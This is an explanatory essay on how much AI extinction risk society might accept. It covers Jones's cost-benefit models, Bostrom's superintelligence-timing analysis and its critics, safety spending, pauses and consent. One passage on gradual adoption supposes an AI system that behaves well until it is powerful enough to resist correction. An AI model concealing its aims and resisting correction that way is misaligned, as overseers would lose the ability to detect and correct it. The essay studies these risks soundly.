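The lower the AI's annual risk, the more total risk society accepts, because it runs the AI for longer. In the top row, society accepts a 50% risk to make people a million times richer, though it is hard to take seriously the idea that anyone wants to be that rich. With a risk aversion of 2, people want much less extra wealth, and the total risk they accept never gets far above 5%.

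The rule also sets different limits for rich and poor people. With a risk aversion of 2, someone who consumes $20,000 a year values a year of life at only 2.5 years' consumption, and would accept an annual risk of up to 4% for 10% growth. Someone who consumes $80,000 values it at 13 years' consumption and would accept less than 0.8%. In *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*, an article from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, Jones adds that the entrepreneurs who build AI may tolerate more risk than the average person. If they do, they might sincerely choose a limit that most people exposed to the risk would reject.

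### A single gamble

Jones's second model replaces the yearly risk with a single gamble. Society either deploys the AI or never does. If it does, there is a one-time chance that everyone dies immediately. If they survive, the economy grows at 10% a year instead of 2% from then on, and people may also live longer. The risk cutoff is the highest one-time extinction risk at which going ahead still raises expected welfare. Writing U for total future wellbeing and δ* for the cutoff,

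δ* = 1 − U(without AI) / U(with AI).

If AI would double total wellbeing, for instance, the cutoff would be 50%.

Jones calculates U by adding up the wellbeing of every future year, counting each year about 2% less than the one before. Half of this reduction is a general discount on the future, and half is mortality, since he assumes that 1% of people die each year, giving a life expectancy of 100. With a risk aversion of 2, each year is worth 7 − 1/*c*, where *c* is consumption as a multiple of today's, so the value of a year approaches a ceiling of 7 as consumption grows.

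A constant 7 a year, with the 2% discount, adds up to 7/0.02 = 350. The total shortfall is 1/(0.02 + 0.02) = 25 with ordinary growth of 2%, and 1/(0.02 + 0.10) = 8.3 with AI-driven growth of 10%. So

U(without AI) = 350 − 25 = 325

U(with AI) = 350 − 8.3 = 341.7

δ* = 1 − 325/341.7 = 4.9%.

Growing five times as fast forever makes the future only about 5% better, because ordinary growth would bring people close to the ceiling anyway.

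Now suppose the AI also halves mortality, from 1% a year to 0.5%, so that people live to 200 on average. The combined discount falls from 2% to 1.5%, which gives

U(with AI) = 7/0.015 − 1/(0.015 + 0.10) = 458

δ* = 1 − 325/458 = 29%.

The table below lists Jones's cutoffs for all his cases. "Infinite consumption" stands for a singularity, in which AI makes everyone infinitely rich at once.

| Risk aversion | 10% growth | 10% growth, mortality halved | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, mortality halved |
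|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

The top row is the least believable. With a risk aversion of 1 or below, infinite wealth would justify any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds that result unappealing and notes that much of economics assumes a value above 1. In the other two rows, infinite wealth barely raises the cutoff, while halving mortality raises it to above 25%.

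Longer life has such a large effect because a second century of life can be as good as the first, whereas extra wealth adds little once people are already rich. Jones describes lower mortality and extinction risk as "in the same units", because to the individual, death from cancer is the same as death from AI. At his discount rate of 1% a year, a person can expect the equivalent of 50 years of life without AI and 67 with it. That alone would justify a 25% risk of extinction (1 − 50/67), even if AI made nobody richer. The result doesn't depend on counting future generations, because the same calculation applies to a single living person who discounts their own future at that rate.

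Someone with a risk aversion of 2 or 3 who puts the risk of extinction at 10% should therefore refuse an AI that would only make them rich, but accept one that would double their lifespan. In his 2025 talk, Jones lowered the cutoff for wealth alone to 2% or less at both levels of risk aversion, and kept the cutoff for halved mortality at about 25%. The case for accepting a large risk therefore depends almost entirely on AI's medical benefits.

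Jones also tried giving more weight to the distant future, which raised or lowered the cutoff depending on whether AI lengthened lives. With infinite consumption and a risk aversion of 2, the cutoff fell from 7.1% to 3.1% if AI didn't lengthen lives, because more was at stake. If AI halved mortality, it rose from 30% to 91%, because every later generation would live longer too. The 91% is fragile because Jones had lowered the discount until the future with AI counted almost in full, and a small further change could have made its value infinite. In a simpler example with no discounting and a fixed number of births, he found that doubling lifespans doubles the population and justifies a risk of up to 50%.

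### Surgery or Russian roulette

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose earlier work did much to draw attention to extinction risk from AI, reached far higher cutoffs by focusing on length of life. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) objects to the common comparison between building superintelligence and playing Russian roulette, because someone who refuses to play is unharmed. He thinks humanity is more like a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation. The operation might kill the patient, but the patient will die of the disease without it. About 170,000 people die every day, and everyone alive today is on course to die too.

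His simplest model, which he calls go/no-go, is a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. He takes the average person to have 40 years left, since global life expectancy is about 73 and the median age is a little over 30. After a successful launch, he supposes, medicine could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. Healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries have about a 0.07% chance of dying each year, and anyone who kept that chance forever would live another 1,400 years on average. If *x* is the probability that the launch kills everyone, it raises life expectancy when

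(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any *x* below 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, for a total of 60, the cutoff would be 33%. Bostrom also considers better lives as well as longer ones. If each year after the launch were twice as good as a year now, 60 years would justify a risk of up to 67%.

Much of the gap between Bostrom's 97% and Jones's 29% comes from discounting. Jones gives distant years less weight, while Bostrom's simplest model gives a year of life in the 34th century the same weight as next year. The next table adds a discount to Bostrom's calculation. He treats the 3% rate as medium in his later models.

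| Years left after a successful launch | Cutoff, no discount | Cutoff, 1% a year | Cutoff, 3% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 33% | 24% | 15% |
| 80 | 50% | 36% | 23% |
| 1,400 | 97% | 69% | 44% |

Without a discount, the middle row amounts to a coin flip between doubling your remaining life and dying immediately. Bostrom says few people would take that bet. Most people seem to value the next ten years more than ten years at the end of a very long life. The go/no-go model leaves out this preference, but his later models include it.

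Bostrom says that his analysis does not by itself support any policy. In the forum discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he also wrote that saying the model shows a 97% risk to be acceptable could be "highly misleading". It shows only that life expectancy would go up under the stated assumptions. His warning is right, but he invited the misreading by heading his table of these cutoffs "Acceptable AI-risk".

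### Whose lives count

Bostrom counts only the interests of people alive today, which is unusual for him because much of his earlier work was about the value of future generations. In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström calls the passage where Bostrom announces this restriction "a kind of deniability clause". If anyone objects that the conclusions are reckless, Bostrom can answer that they aren't his recommendations and that he was only exploring one perspective. Häggström thinks Bostrom should take responsibility for publishing this analysis first and postponing the one that includes future people, which may never appear.

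A forum commenter asked what would have happened if an earlier generation had reasoned in the same way. By that reasoning, a 3% chance of success justifies the gamble when people have 1,400 years to gain and 40 to lose. If one past generation had taken that 97% risk of extinction, we would almost certainly not be here.

Bostrom replied that he sees this view as one part of a more plausible ethics, not as his overall position, and that it is useful to work out what each part implies on its own. He added that governments in practice come closer to serving their current citizens than to weighing all possible future people equally. The commenter agreed about governments but pointed out that caring less about future people is very different from not minding extinction so long as everyone alive today does well. Bostrom's reply supports studying the question but gives little reason for a government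 to use the answer.

Even among people alive today, the gamble is much better for some than for others. Suppose superintelligence would add 20 years to everyone's life if it didn't cause extinction. An 80-year-old with eight years left would then have 28, and could accept a risk of up to 71% without lowering her life expectancy. A ten-year-old with 65 years left would have 85, and could accept no more than 24%. At a risk of 50%, going ahead would raise the 80-year-old's life expectancy from 8 years to 14 and cut the ten-year-old's from 65 to about 43.

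Bostrom acknowledges this conflict. He says that old, sick and poor people have less to lose and should generally want superintelligence sooner, and that anyone who gives priority to the worst off should lean towards wanting it sooner too. He adds that grandparents may prefer more caution for their grandchildren's sake, but grandchildren also want their grandparents to live, so these two concerns roughly cancel out.

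Bostrom also considers the view that a person who reaches 70 has had a full life and gains little from more years. That view would favour much more caution, because the young could lose most of their lives while the old had almost nothing to gain. He rejects it, arguing that life seems complete by old age mainly because old age now brings illness and loss. He cites a 1998 survey of hospital patients aged 80 and over by Tsevat, Dawson and colleagues, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. The survey is good evidence that very old people want to go on living, but not of how much risk they would impose on a child to do so.

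Häggström doubts that people want anything like the trade Bostrom describes. He guesses that an average person, asked what chance of dying in an AI apocalypse they would accept for the prospect of living to 1,000, would dismiss the question rather than accept even 1%. He offers no survey to support this, but the economists' figures have a related weakness. Jones's $10 million is a price for small risks, and what people will pay to avoid a 1 in 100,000 chance of death may be a poor guide to whether they would accept a one-in-four chance.

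Häggström adds that Bostrom doesn't discuss consent. A commenter on the forum had similarly objected that the surgery comparison leaves out the patient's right to decide. Bostrom replied that analysing an operation can inform the patient's decision without replacing it.

### Would superintelligence lengthen everyone's life?

The largest cutoffs depend on a medical breakthrough that nobody has yet made. One commenter objected that 1,400 years looked arbitrary, and that a million or a billion years would have favoured an immediate launch in all but extreme cases. Bostrom conceded that he had picked the figure "somewhat arbitrarily", to illustrate that life expectancy can rise even at high levels of AI risk. Once the figure is large, its exact size has little effect on the go/no-go cutoff. Halving it to 700 years would still give a cutoff of 94%. The cutoff depends much more on whether people's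 lives would be extended dramatically or modestly.

Other commenters doubted that everyone would get the treatment. If only the world's 3,000 or so billionaires lived 1,400 years and nobody else gained anything, average life expectancy would rise from 40 years to 40.0005, and the cutoff would drop from 97% to about 1 in 80,000. If a tenth of the population got it, the average would be 176 years and the cutoff 77%. But at that cutoff, the other nine-tenths would face a 77% chance of death for no benefit, which the population average doesn't reflect.

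The go/no-go model also assumes that without superintelligence people will go on dying as they do now. Several commenters suggested other ways to extend life, including ordinary medical research, narrower kinds of AI, and cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope that future doctors can revive them). Suppose there is a 20% chance that one of these would give people the same 1,400 years within their lifetimes. Giving up superintelligence would then leave them with an expected 312 years instead of 40, and the cutoff would fall from 97% to 78%.

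Bostrom agreed that progress on longevity would be a good reason to wait longer. But he thinks medical progress has been slow so far, and that few people want cryonics even though it may already work. In the paper he finds that a sharp fall in mortality before superintelligence arrives would favour more delay. But as one critic complained, he never estimates how likely such a fall is, although he explores the pace of safety research in detail.

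Both Jones and Bostrom also treat death as the worst possible outcome. An existential catastrophe could leave people alive but permanently controlled by an AI or whoever commands it, and some such lives might be worse than death. If failure meant 1,400 years of life that were as bad as the years after success would be good, Bostrom's cutoff would fall from 97% to 49%.

### Is extinction only the sum of everyone's deaths?

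A person has the same 10% chance of dying from an event with a 10% chance of killing everyone as from one that is certain to kill a random tenth of the population. Jones's model treats the two events as equally bad. He acknowledges in his conclusion that many people feel they aren't, and that this could justify lower cutoffs for acceptable risk.

Bostrom's model has the same feature. In a footnote, he allows the probability of doom to stand for the expected share of humanity that a launch would kill. A commenter inferred that a launch certain to kill 97% of people, and to give the remaining 3% another 1,400 years, would just about pass the go/no-go test. Almost everyone would find that monstrous. Yet the commenter argued that a 97% chance of extinction is even worse, because it would probably leave nobody, while killing 97% of people would leave about 250 million survivors who could have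 children and rebuild.

Bostrom answered that killing a random share of the population may be morally different from allowing technology to advance, even if the expected results are identical. He added that the killing would create extreme inequality between victims and survivors. These points help explain why the certain massacre seems so bad, but they don't address the argument that extinction is worse because nobody is left to rebuild.

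Suppose that people value humanity's survival in itself, over and above their own wellbeing, and that extinction would destroy this value but AI would not add to it. With Jones's numbers, the cutoff would fall from 29% to 17% if this value equaled that of all the wellbeing in the future without AI. If it were ten times as large, the cutoff would fall to 3.6%, which is lower than the original cutoff for wealth alone.

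Even if the risk is below the cutoff, waiting may be better than going ahead immediately. The cutoffs come from comparing deploying AI now with never deploying it, and a patient who would accept a 20% risk of dying in surgery should still wait a month for a surgeon who can lower it to 5%, if the disease allows it. In Bostrom's later models, waiting makes AI safer, and a delay is often the better choice. Jones noted in *The A.I. Dilemma* that it may be best to delay until the risk can fall no further, and that calculations like his apply only then. He later turned to spending on safety in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025).

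## When is it worth spending money or waiting to lower the risk?

A society that thinks AI is worth the danger can still make it less dangerous first, by paying for safety research or by waiting while researchers do it. Whether either is worthwhile depends on how much it lowers the risk.

Lowering the chance of extinction by 0.01 percentage points prevents 34,000 expected deaths among the 340 million people in the United States. At a value of $10 million per statistical life, that reduction is worth $340 billion, or about 1% of a year's GDP. It is worth the same whether the risk falls from 10% to 9.99% or from 0.1% to 0.09%. The starting level still matters because a large risk is usually easier to reduce by that amount than a small one.

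### How much to spend

Jones compares the risk from AI with Covid-19. The pandemic carried a mortality risk of about 0.3%, and the United States gave up nearly 4% of GDP to limit it. Many experts think the risk from AI over the next decade is at least as large, so a similar effort might be reasonable. Jones puts limited weight on the comparison and concedes that there is little reason to think 4% was the right amount. Lashkari, an economist at the New York Fed, responds in *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”* that the deaths and the costs were both clear during Covid, but it is much less clear what spending on AI safety would achieve.

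Jones's model assumes that AI will be developed regardless and asks what share of GDP, *s*, to spend on making it safer. At the best level of spending,

*s* / (1 − *s*) = effectiveness × risk × value of life.

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The value of life is the value of a person's remaining years, measured in years of consumption. At $10 million for a life and $56,000 for a year's consumption, it is about 180. With a 1% risk and an effectiveness of 0.01, which Jones considers a low estimate, the right-hand side is 0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%, so society should spend just under 2% of GDP.

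In Jones's full model, each extra dollar removes less risk than the one before. In the baseline, the danger comes at the end of ten years, half of the risk is avoidable, and spending one year's GDP would remove half of that avoidable part. The best level of spending is then 15.8% of GDP every year for a 1% risk, and 8.3% for a 0.5% risk. When Jones ran ten million simulations with the risk anywhere between 0% and 2%, the best level averaged 8.1%, but it was zero in a third of them, because the risk was tiny or the money did too little to reduce it.

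The paper gives no exact point at which spending stops being worthwhile, but one can be calculated from its equations. The first dollar is worth spending only if

6.93 × 0.5 × risk × 122 > 1.

In the inequality, 6.93 (−10 × ln 0.5) is the rate at which spending removes avoidable risk, and 0.5 is the share of the risk that is avoidable. The 122 is the value of life at the end of the decade, when a 40-year-old has three-quarters of their remaining years left, discounted at 1% a year. The inequality holds for any risk above 0.24%. Below that, the best amount to spend in the baseline model is zero.

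These figures are too high because the model compares the lives saved with one year of spending, although people pay for ten. At 15.8% of a GDP per head of $85,000, the baseline programme costs each American about $134,000 over the decade. It lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%, which is worth about $33,000 per person if a life is valued at $10 million. Jones spreads what people would pay over ten or twenty years in his introduction, but not in his main equation. Correcting this multiplies the break-even risk by ten, to 2.4%, and what the paper recommends for a 1% risk applies instead to a 10% risk.

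The next table applies the correction. Its last column also counts one future generation as large as the present one, as Jones does in one variant.

| Extinction risk over the decade | Yearly share of GDP, Jones's equation | With all ten years' cost counted | Also counting one future generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5% | 8.3% | 0% | 0% |
| 1% | 15.8% | 0% | 4.9% |
| 2% | 23.2% | 0% | 12.5% |
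| 10% | 40% | 15.8% | 29.5% |

Jones has since published the paper as a chapter of the National Bureau of Economic Research book *The Economics of Transformative AI*. In an article for Stanford's business school, Gilson (2026) still gives an average of just over 8% and says the United States should spend at least 1% of GDP, more than $310 billion a year. For comparison, Lashkari puts American spending on preventing climate change at 0.6–1.2%.

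The corrected zeros depend on a guess that spending a year's GDP on safety would remove only half of the avoidable risk, so they don't show that a 1% risk deserves no money. If that spending would remove 90%, the corrected break-even risk would fall from 2.4% to 0.7%, and if it would remove only 10%, the break-even risk would rise to about 16%. Nobody has measured how much it would remove. The model also averages over everything the money might buy. A few cheap measures, such as better security at the leading laboratories, could easily be worth funding even when the risk is too low to justify a programme costing 1% of GDP.

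Some economists have instead asked how much it would be worth giving up to remove the risk completely. In *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), Growiec and Prettner find that avoiding a 10% chance of immediate extinction would justify giving up 87.5% of all consumption every year. That figure assumes the sacrifice would eliminate the risk, which no available measure can guarantee.

### One more year

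Lashkari also points out that most proposals for making AI safer would affect how fast companies develop it, so lowering the risk would take time as well as money. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the paper in which Bostrom compared superintelligence to surgery, models this delay. In the model, safety work lowers the risk of a launch by a fixed percentage each year, while people continue to die of other causes.

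Let *P* be the probability that a launch today kills everyone, *d* the amount by which a year of safety work would lower it, and *m* the share of people who die in a year. If the launch happens today, a person alive now has a probability of 1 − *P* of getting the long life that superintelligence might bring. If it happens next year, they must first survive the year and then face the smaller risk. Waiting improves their chances when

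(1 − *m*)(1 − *P* + *d*) > 1 − *P*.

For small *m*, this is almost the same as

*d* / (1 − *P*) > *m*.

Another year's wait is worthwhile, then, if the fall in risk, divided by the chance of success, exceeds annual mortality. (This simplifies Bostrom's formula by leaving out the extra year of ordinary life that people get by waiting, which is small next to 1,400 years.)

Bostrom sets *m* at 2.5%, because the average person has about 40 years left to live and 1/40 is 2.5%. If the risk is 10%, a year's delay would have to lower it by at least 2.25 percentage points (0.9 × 2.5%) to be worthwhile.

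But far fewer than 2.5% of people will die next year. That figure assumes that everyone faces the same chance of death every year, but most people have a low chance now and a much higher one later. Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to 62 million a year, or 0.76% of the world's population. At that death rate, a year's delay needs to lower a 10% risk by only 0.68 percentage points to be worthwhile. The death rate among people alive today will rise as they age, so 0.76% is about right for a wait of a few years but too low for a wait of several decades.

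The assumed annual death rate can reverse the recommendation. If safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, a 10% risk falls by one percentage point in the first year. With a death rate of 2.5%, the launch should go ahead at once. With a rate of 0.76%, it is worth waiting nearly four years, until the risk is down to 6.7%. Bostrom's model is therefore biased towards haste when the choice is between launching now and launching in a few years.

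His results, with the 2.5% mortality and no discounting, look like this:

| Yearly fall in the risk | Starting risk 5% | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 1% of it | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Wait 14 years |
| 10% of it | Launch now | Wait 8 months | Wait 9 years | Wait 14 years |
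| 50% of it | Wait 7 months | Wait 2.6 years | Wait 3.9 years | Wait 4.6 years |
| 90% of it | Wait 8 months | Wait 1.3 years | Wait 1.7 years | Wait 1.9 years |

The longest waits are in the middle rows, where safety work progresses at a moderate rate. If safety work is useless, waiting only lets more people die of other causes, and if it is very fast, a short wait is enough. Discounting the future at 3% a year makes people more willing to wait, because the centuries they hope to gain count for less. For a starting risk of 50% that falls by 1% of its current level each year, discounting changes the best choice from launching now to waiting 29 years.

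Bostrom also reports how much risk remains at the best time to launch. In a version that adds discounting, better lives after the launch and some aversion to risk, a person who starts with a 50% risk should launch when it falls to 21% if safety work removes a tenth of the risk each year, 4% if it removes half, and 1.3% if it removes nine-tenths. A person with the same values would therefore accept a 21% risk when safety work is slow but refuse a 2% risk when it is fast, which makes it hard to defend any single probability as the point where waiting should stop.

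The timing of a pause matters as well as its length. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* assumes that safety work goes fastest just after a system capable of becoming superintelligent exists, because researchers can then study the system itself. At the rates Bostrom picked for illustration, this work would roughly halve the risk in the first 16 months and progress slowly afterwards. If such a system existed today and had a 20% chance of killing everyone, the best pause would be those 16 months. In the model, it is also better to speed up development before such a system exists, so that the productive period starts sooner. That conclusion depends on the invented rates and on developers actually stopping once they have the system.

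Safety tests would let developers decide how long to wait based on the results. In one of Bostrom's scenarios, tests lengthen the average wait from 1.3 to 3.2 years and cut the average risk at launch from 20% to 17%. In another, they shorten the wait by two years, because systems that keep passing can launch sooner, and the risk at launch rises slightly.

### Going slowly when mistakes are permanent

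Companies needn't release a new technology everywhere at once. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy that can adopt one sector by sector. The technology raises growth, but it may turn out to have a disastrous use, and if it does, some of the sectors that have adopted it will be unable to go back. A sector should adopt when

yearly gain > yearly chance of disaster × chance of being stuck × lasting loss.

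Suppose a sector would gain 2 units a year from adopting AI but, if disaster struck, would have a 50% chance of being stuck and suffering a lasting loss of 1,000 units. At a 1% yearly chance of disaster, the expected loss is 5 units a year, which exceeds the gain, so the sector should wait. Once the yearly chance falls to 0.3%, the expected loss is 1.5 units, and the sector should adopt.

The probability that the technology is disastrous falls with every year that passes without a disaster. Someone who starts at 10%, and expects a disastrous technology to cause a disaster at a rate of 20% a year, would be down to 1.5% after ten years without one. It is usually best to adopt the technology slowly at first and speed up later, starting with the sectors where a disaster would do the least damage.

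Acemoglu and Lensman also find that when the possible damage is large, a technology that improves faster should eventually spread more slowly. A more capable technology does more harm when it goes wrong. And if it promises enormous gains far into the future, starting a few years later loses only a small part of them. This counts against the common view that AI's promise is itself a reason to hurry. But their model leaves out deaths from disease, which make waiting so harmful in Bostrom's.

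The model applies less well to loss of control than to harms like disinformation, one of the paper's examples. It assumes that people learn about the danger at the same rate however widely they use the technology, and that a year without disaster is evidence of lower risk. But an AI system that behaved well until it was powerful enough to resist correction would also produce many years without disaster. Acemoglu and Lensman ask readers to treat their conclusions with caution, and note that measuring damage in lost output may not suit extinction.

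### Pauses that raise the risk

This section has so far assumed that waiting always makes the launch safer. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, distinguishes step risk, which comes from building a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet, from state risk, which comes from having today's models in use. A pause delays the next step but makes it safer only if researchers learn something in the meantime, and state risk continues throughout. If existing models carry a 0.1% risk of catastrophe each month, a year's pause in which researchers learn nothing adds about 1.2 percentage points to the total risk.

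How researchers use a pause can greatly affect how much it lowers the risk. Gan models a laboratory that first puts all its computing power into safety research and then develops AI along its original path, up to a year late. The laboratory's computing power doubles every six months, so after a year's delay it needs only an eighth of that power to follow the original path, instead of half, which leaves more for safety research. In Gan's scenario, this lowers the probability of losing control of AI from 75% to 8%, while customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services. The 75% comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The benefit also depends on how productive safety research is, which Gan says nobody knows.

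Pauses can also go wrong politically. Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways this could happen. Research could move to less careful countries or into secret military programmes. Chips and algorithms could keep improving during the pause, making progress dangerously abrupt when it ends. A pause that comes too early could look pointless and make people unwilling to pause again when it would help. A temporary pause could also become permanent. Bostrom gives no probabilities for any of these, so we can't conclude from his list that a pause would probably backfire.

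The rule for one more year can account for the chance that a pause backfires. Suppose a one-year pause would lower a 10% risk to 7% if it worked, but has a 30% chance of driving research to reckless developers and raising the risk to 15%. The average risk would then be 0.7 × 7% + 0.3 × 15%, or 9.4%. This 0.6-point fall is just short of the 0.68 points needed to make up for a year of ordinary deaths. If the chance of backfiring were 25%, the average risk would fall by 1 point, which is enough to justify the pause under the rule.

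Bostrom thinks the least dangerous kind of pause is one in which the leading developer uses up its own lead, because no new authority is needed to enforce it and it ends automatically when a rival catches up. But he estimates that current leads are a few months. An international agreement could last longer, though it gets harder to police over time. In the model in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a rival needs 12 months to catch up with the leader at the start of a pause. After two years in which everyone respects the pause, the rival needs under six months, so inspectors would have about half as long to catch a cheat.

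### Counting future generations

Bostrom's model counts only people alive today, so the main harm from waiting is that some of them die of disease and old age. For someone who cares only about humanity's long-term survival, those deaths don't count against waiting, since new generations replace the people who die. The danger in waiting is then that something else might destroy humanity first, such as a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic. The same rule applies, with the yearly risk of extinction from other causes in place of mortality. Binder reached essentially this result in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*.

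The next table starts from a 10% risk and assumes that each year safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk. The 0.1% in the last row is only an illustration.

| Yearly cost of waiting | Smallest fall that justifies another year | Best wait |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% (Bostrom's mortality) | 2.25 points | None |
| 0.76% (the world's death rate) | 0.68 points | Nearly 4 years |
| 0.1% (extinction from other causes) | 0.09 points | 22 years |

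Most people care about both the living and the future, so they fall between the last two rows. Someone who values humanity's survival nine times as much as the gains to people alive today should wait about 18 years. For anyone who gives the future this much weight, the pause with a 30% chance of backfiring is easily worth it, though it narrowly wasn't when only the living counted.

A long wait makes sense only if the world is reasonably safe during it. Suppose a pause left governments and criminals with AI systems that could design pathogens but not defend against them. The yearly risk from other causes could then rise to 1%, and the best wait would be little more than a year, even for someone who cared only about the distant future. To justify a long wait, progress on safety may also have to continue for decades, and Bostrom expects it to slow down.

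Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity as a whole. He worried more about people who value only their own survival, since they should accept riskier gambles than humanity. Such a developer might wait for something much safer if the risk were 30%, but launch at once if researchers gave them a technique that cut it to 10%.

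## Should the limit be stricter than costs and benefits suggest?

Cost-benefit calculations can justify large risks. In Jones's model, doubling lifespans would justify accepting a chance of extinction above 25%. Many philosophers and lawyers would call that limit far too loose. Some object that the calculation leaves people out, and others that nobody should risk everyone's life just because the expected gains outweigh the expected losses. One of their arguments, taken literally, would forbid almost any activity.

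### People who would never be born

In *Reasons and Persons*, Derek Parfit (1984) compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He expected most readers to think the bigger difference was between peace and the first war. He thought the difference between the two wars was much bigger, because survivors of the first could rebuild and the Earth will stay habitable for another billion years or so.

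Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber (2019) put a similar question to the public in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*. Only about a quarter of people agreed with Parfit, but about three-quarters did when told that humanity would otherwise have a long and very good future.

Toby Ord (2020), in *The Precipice*, adds that extinction would also betray the past, since each generation inherits what earlier ones built and expected to pass on. That reason doesn't depend on how many people are still to come, but the effect of future generations on a risk limit does. Suppose AI would make the rest of living people's lives better by a fraction *b*, and would do nothing for later generations beyond letting them exist as they would have anyway. If those generations matter *W* times as much as everyone alive today, the highest acceptable risk is

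*b* / (1 + *b* + *W*).

With *b* at 0.4, the limit is 29% if future people are given no weight. It falls to 3.5% if together they matter ten times as much as everyone alive today, and to 0.04% if they matter a thousand times as much. If the population stayed at ten billion for a billion years and each person lived 80 years, future people would outnumber today's population by about 15 million to one. Giving each of them the same weight as a person alive today puts the limit at about 1 in 38 million.

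The limit falls this way only because AI in the example brings no lasting benefit to later generations. If AI also made every future life 40% better, and nothing else would ever do so, *W* would cancel out and the limit would stay at 29% no matter how many people lived in the future.

The limit can even rise, as it did when Jones assumed that AI would halve mortality. The next table extends his results for an AI that makes everyone infinitely rich, assuming a risk aversion of 2 and a discount that includes ordinary mortality.

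| Yearly discount on the future | Highest acceptable risk, wealth only | Highest acceptable risk, wealth and halved mortality |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 1% | 4.8% | 52% |
| 0.55% | 3.1% | 91% |
| 0.1% | 0.7% | Anything short of certainty |

Halving mortality lowers the discount rate by half a percentage point. This raises the value of the future by a third if the rate starts at 2%, but makes it 11 times as large if the rate starts at 0.55%. In the second case, people will accept almost any risk to halve mortality.

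This reversal assumes that the choice is between building AI now and never building it. If humanity could have the same long lives a century later, someone who cares about the next billion years would lose only a ten-millionth of that time by waiting. Bostrom made this point in *Astronomical Waste* (2003), calculating that lowering existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. Jones's result therefore gives longtermists little reason to hurry, though it counts against giving up AI permanently.

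A billion-year future is also doubtful. In *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023), the philosopher David Thorstad points out that a dangerous world has a short expected future, so saving it once achieves less. If other dangers carry a 0.1% risk of extinction every year, humanity can expect about 1,000 more years. Future people would then outnumber the living by about 12 to 1, and the limit in the first example would be 2.9%. A limit in the millionths requires believing that humanity will soon become very safe and stay that way.

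Some philosophers give no weight to people who might never exist, because nobody is worse off for not having been born. They can still think extinction is worse than the sum of the deaths it causes. In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), Samuel Scheffler imagines learning that the Earth will be destroyed thirty days after your own death, at the end of a normal life. He argues that cancer research, scholarship and much else would lose their point. His argument supports a stricter limit than Jones's, but it's hard to see how it could support 1 in 38 million.

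### Taking the risk more than once

*On extinction risk over time and AI*, a forum post, argues that the acceptable risk is zero, with two exceptions. A society open to persuasion will accept one extinction risk for some benefit, then another, until one of them ends in extinction. Promising to stop later doesn't help, because the society can repeat the promise each time, so it has to set the limit now. The post compares this to playing Russian roulette a hundred times for a million dollars a round, with about a 1 in 83 million chance of surviving.

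The arithmetic is right, but it doesn't follow that the acceptable risk is zero. A society that accepted a 1% risk once, then 0.5%, then 0.25%, and kept halving, would never take a total risk above 2%. The argument rules out a fixed limit on each decision with no limit on the total. One commenter replied that AI companies don't expect to take such a risk a hundred times. They hope that a safe superintelligence would make further gambles unnecessary by protecting humanity from later dangers. Good evidence that it would do so could justify one large gamble.

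The post makes exceptions for AI that lowers the total risk of extinction, for example by helping to prevent nuclear war, and for cases where the alternative is worse than extinction, such as a permanent world dictatorship. People most often cite these same benefits as reasons to build AI quickly, so the exceptions leave much of the dispute open.

### Consent

A surgeon may not operate on a patient who refuses, even if the operation would probably help. AI companies impose whatever risk their work carries on 8.2 billion people, very few of whom have had a say. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one developer's safety policy 0% for how it set its risk tolerance. The assessment found no evidence that the developer had asked the public or regulators what risk was acceptable, and no attempt to justify departing from other industries' norms. According to the think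 tank CFG's *Establishing AI risk thresholds*, government agencies commonly decide how much risk is acceptable in nuclear power, food, medicine and aviation, and developers must then show that their products are safe enough.

Requiring everyone's consent would go too far. Every driver endangers pedestrians who never agreed, and if each of them had a veto, nobody could drive. In *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance*, the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson (2003) proposed a weaker test, under which people may be exposed to a risk if the exposure is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to their advantage. Driving roughly passes, since most people who face the danger also benefit from cars and roads.

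AI development can be justified only if its benefits spread widely. Suppose a company with 5,000 employees keeps 2% of the total gains from a risky system. If the system caused extinction, the company's employees would make up only 0.00006% of the people killed. Because they would die too, they have more reason to be careful than the owner of a distant chemical plant. But a company that weighs its own gains against its own deaths will still accept far too much risk. Lawsuits don't solve this problem, because no court could compensate the victims after an extinction, and the threat of being sued does little to deter anyone beforehand.

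In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), the engineer Chauncey Starr compared death rates across activities and concluded that people accept about a thousand times more risk from voluntary activities than from involuntary ones with similar benefits. Applying that factor to a limit on risks people haven't chosen would reduce Jones's 29% to about 0.03%. But the factor is unreliable, because Starr assumed that the risks people live with are the risks they find acceptable, which is doubtful for anyone who can't avoid them.

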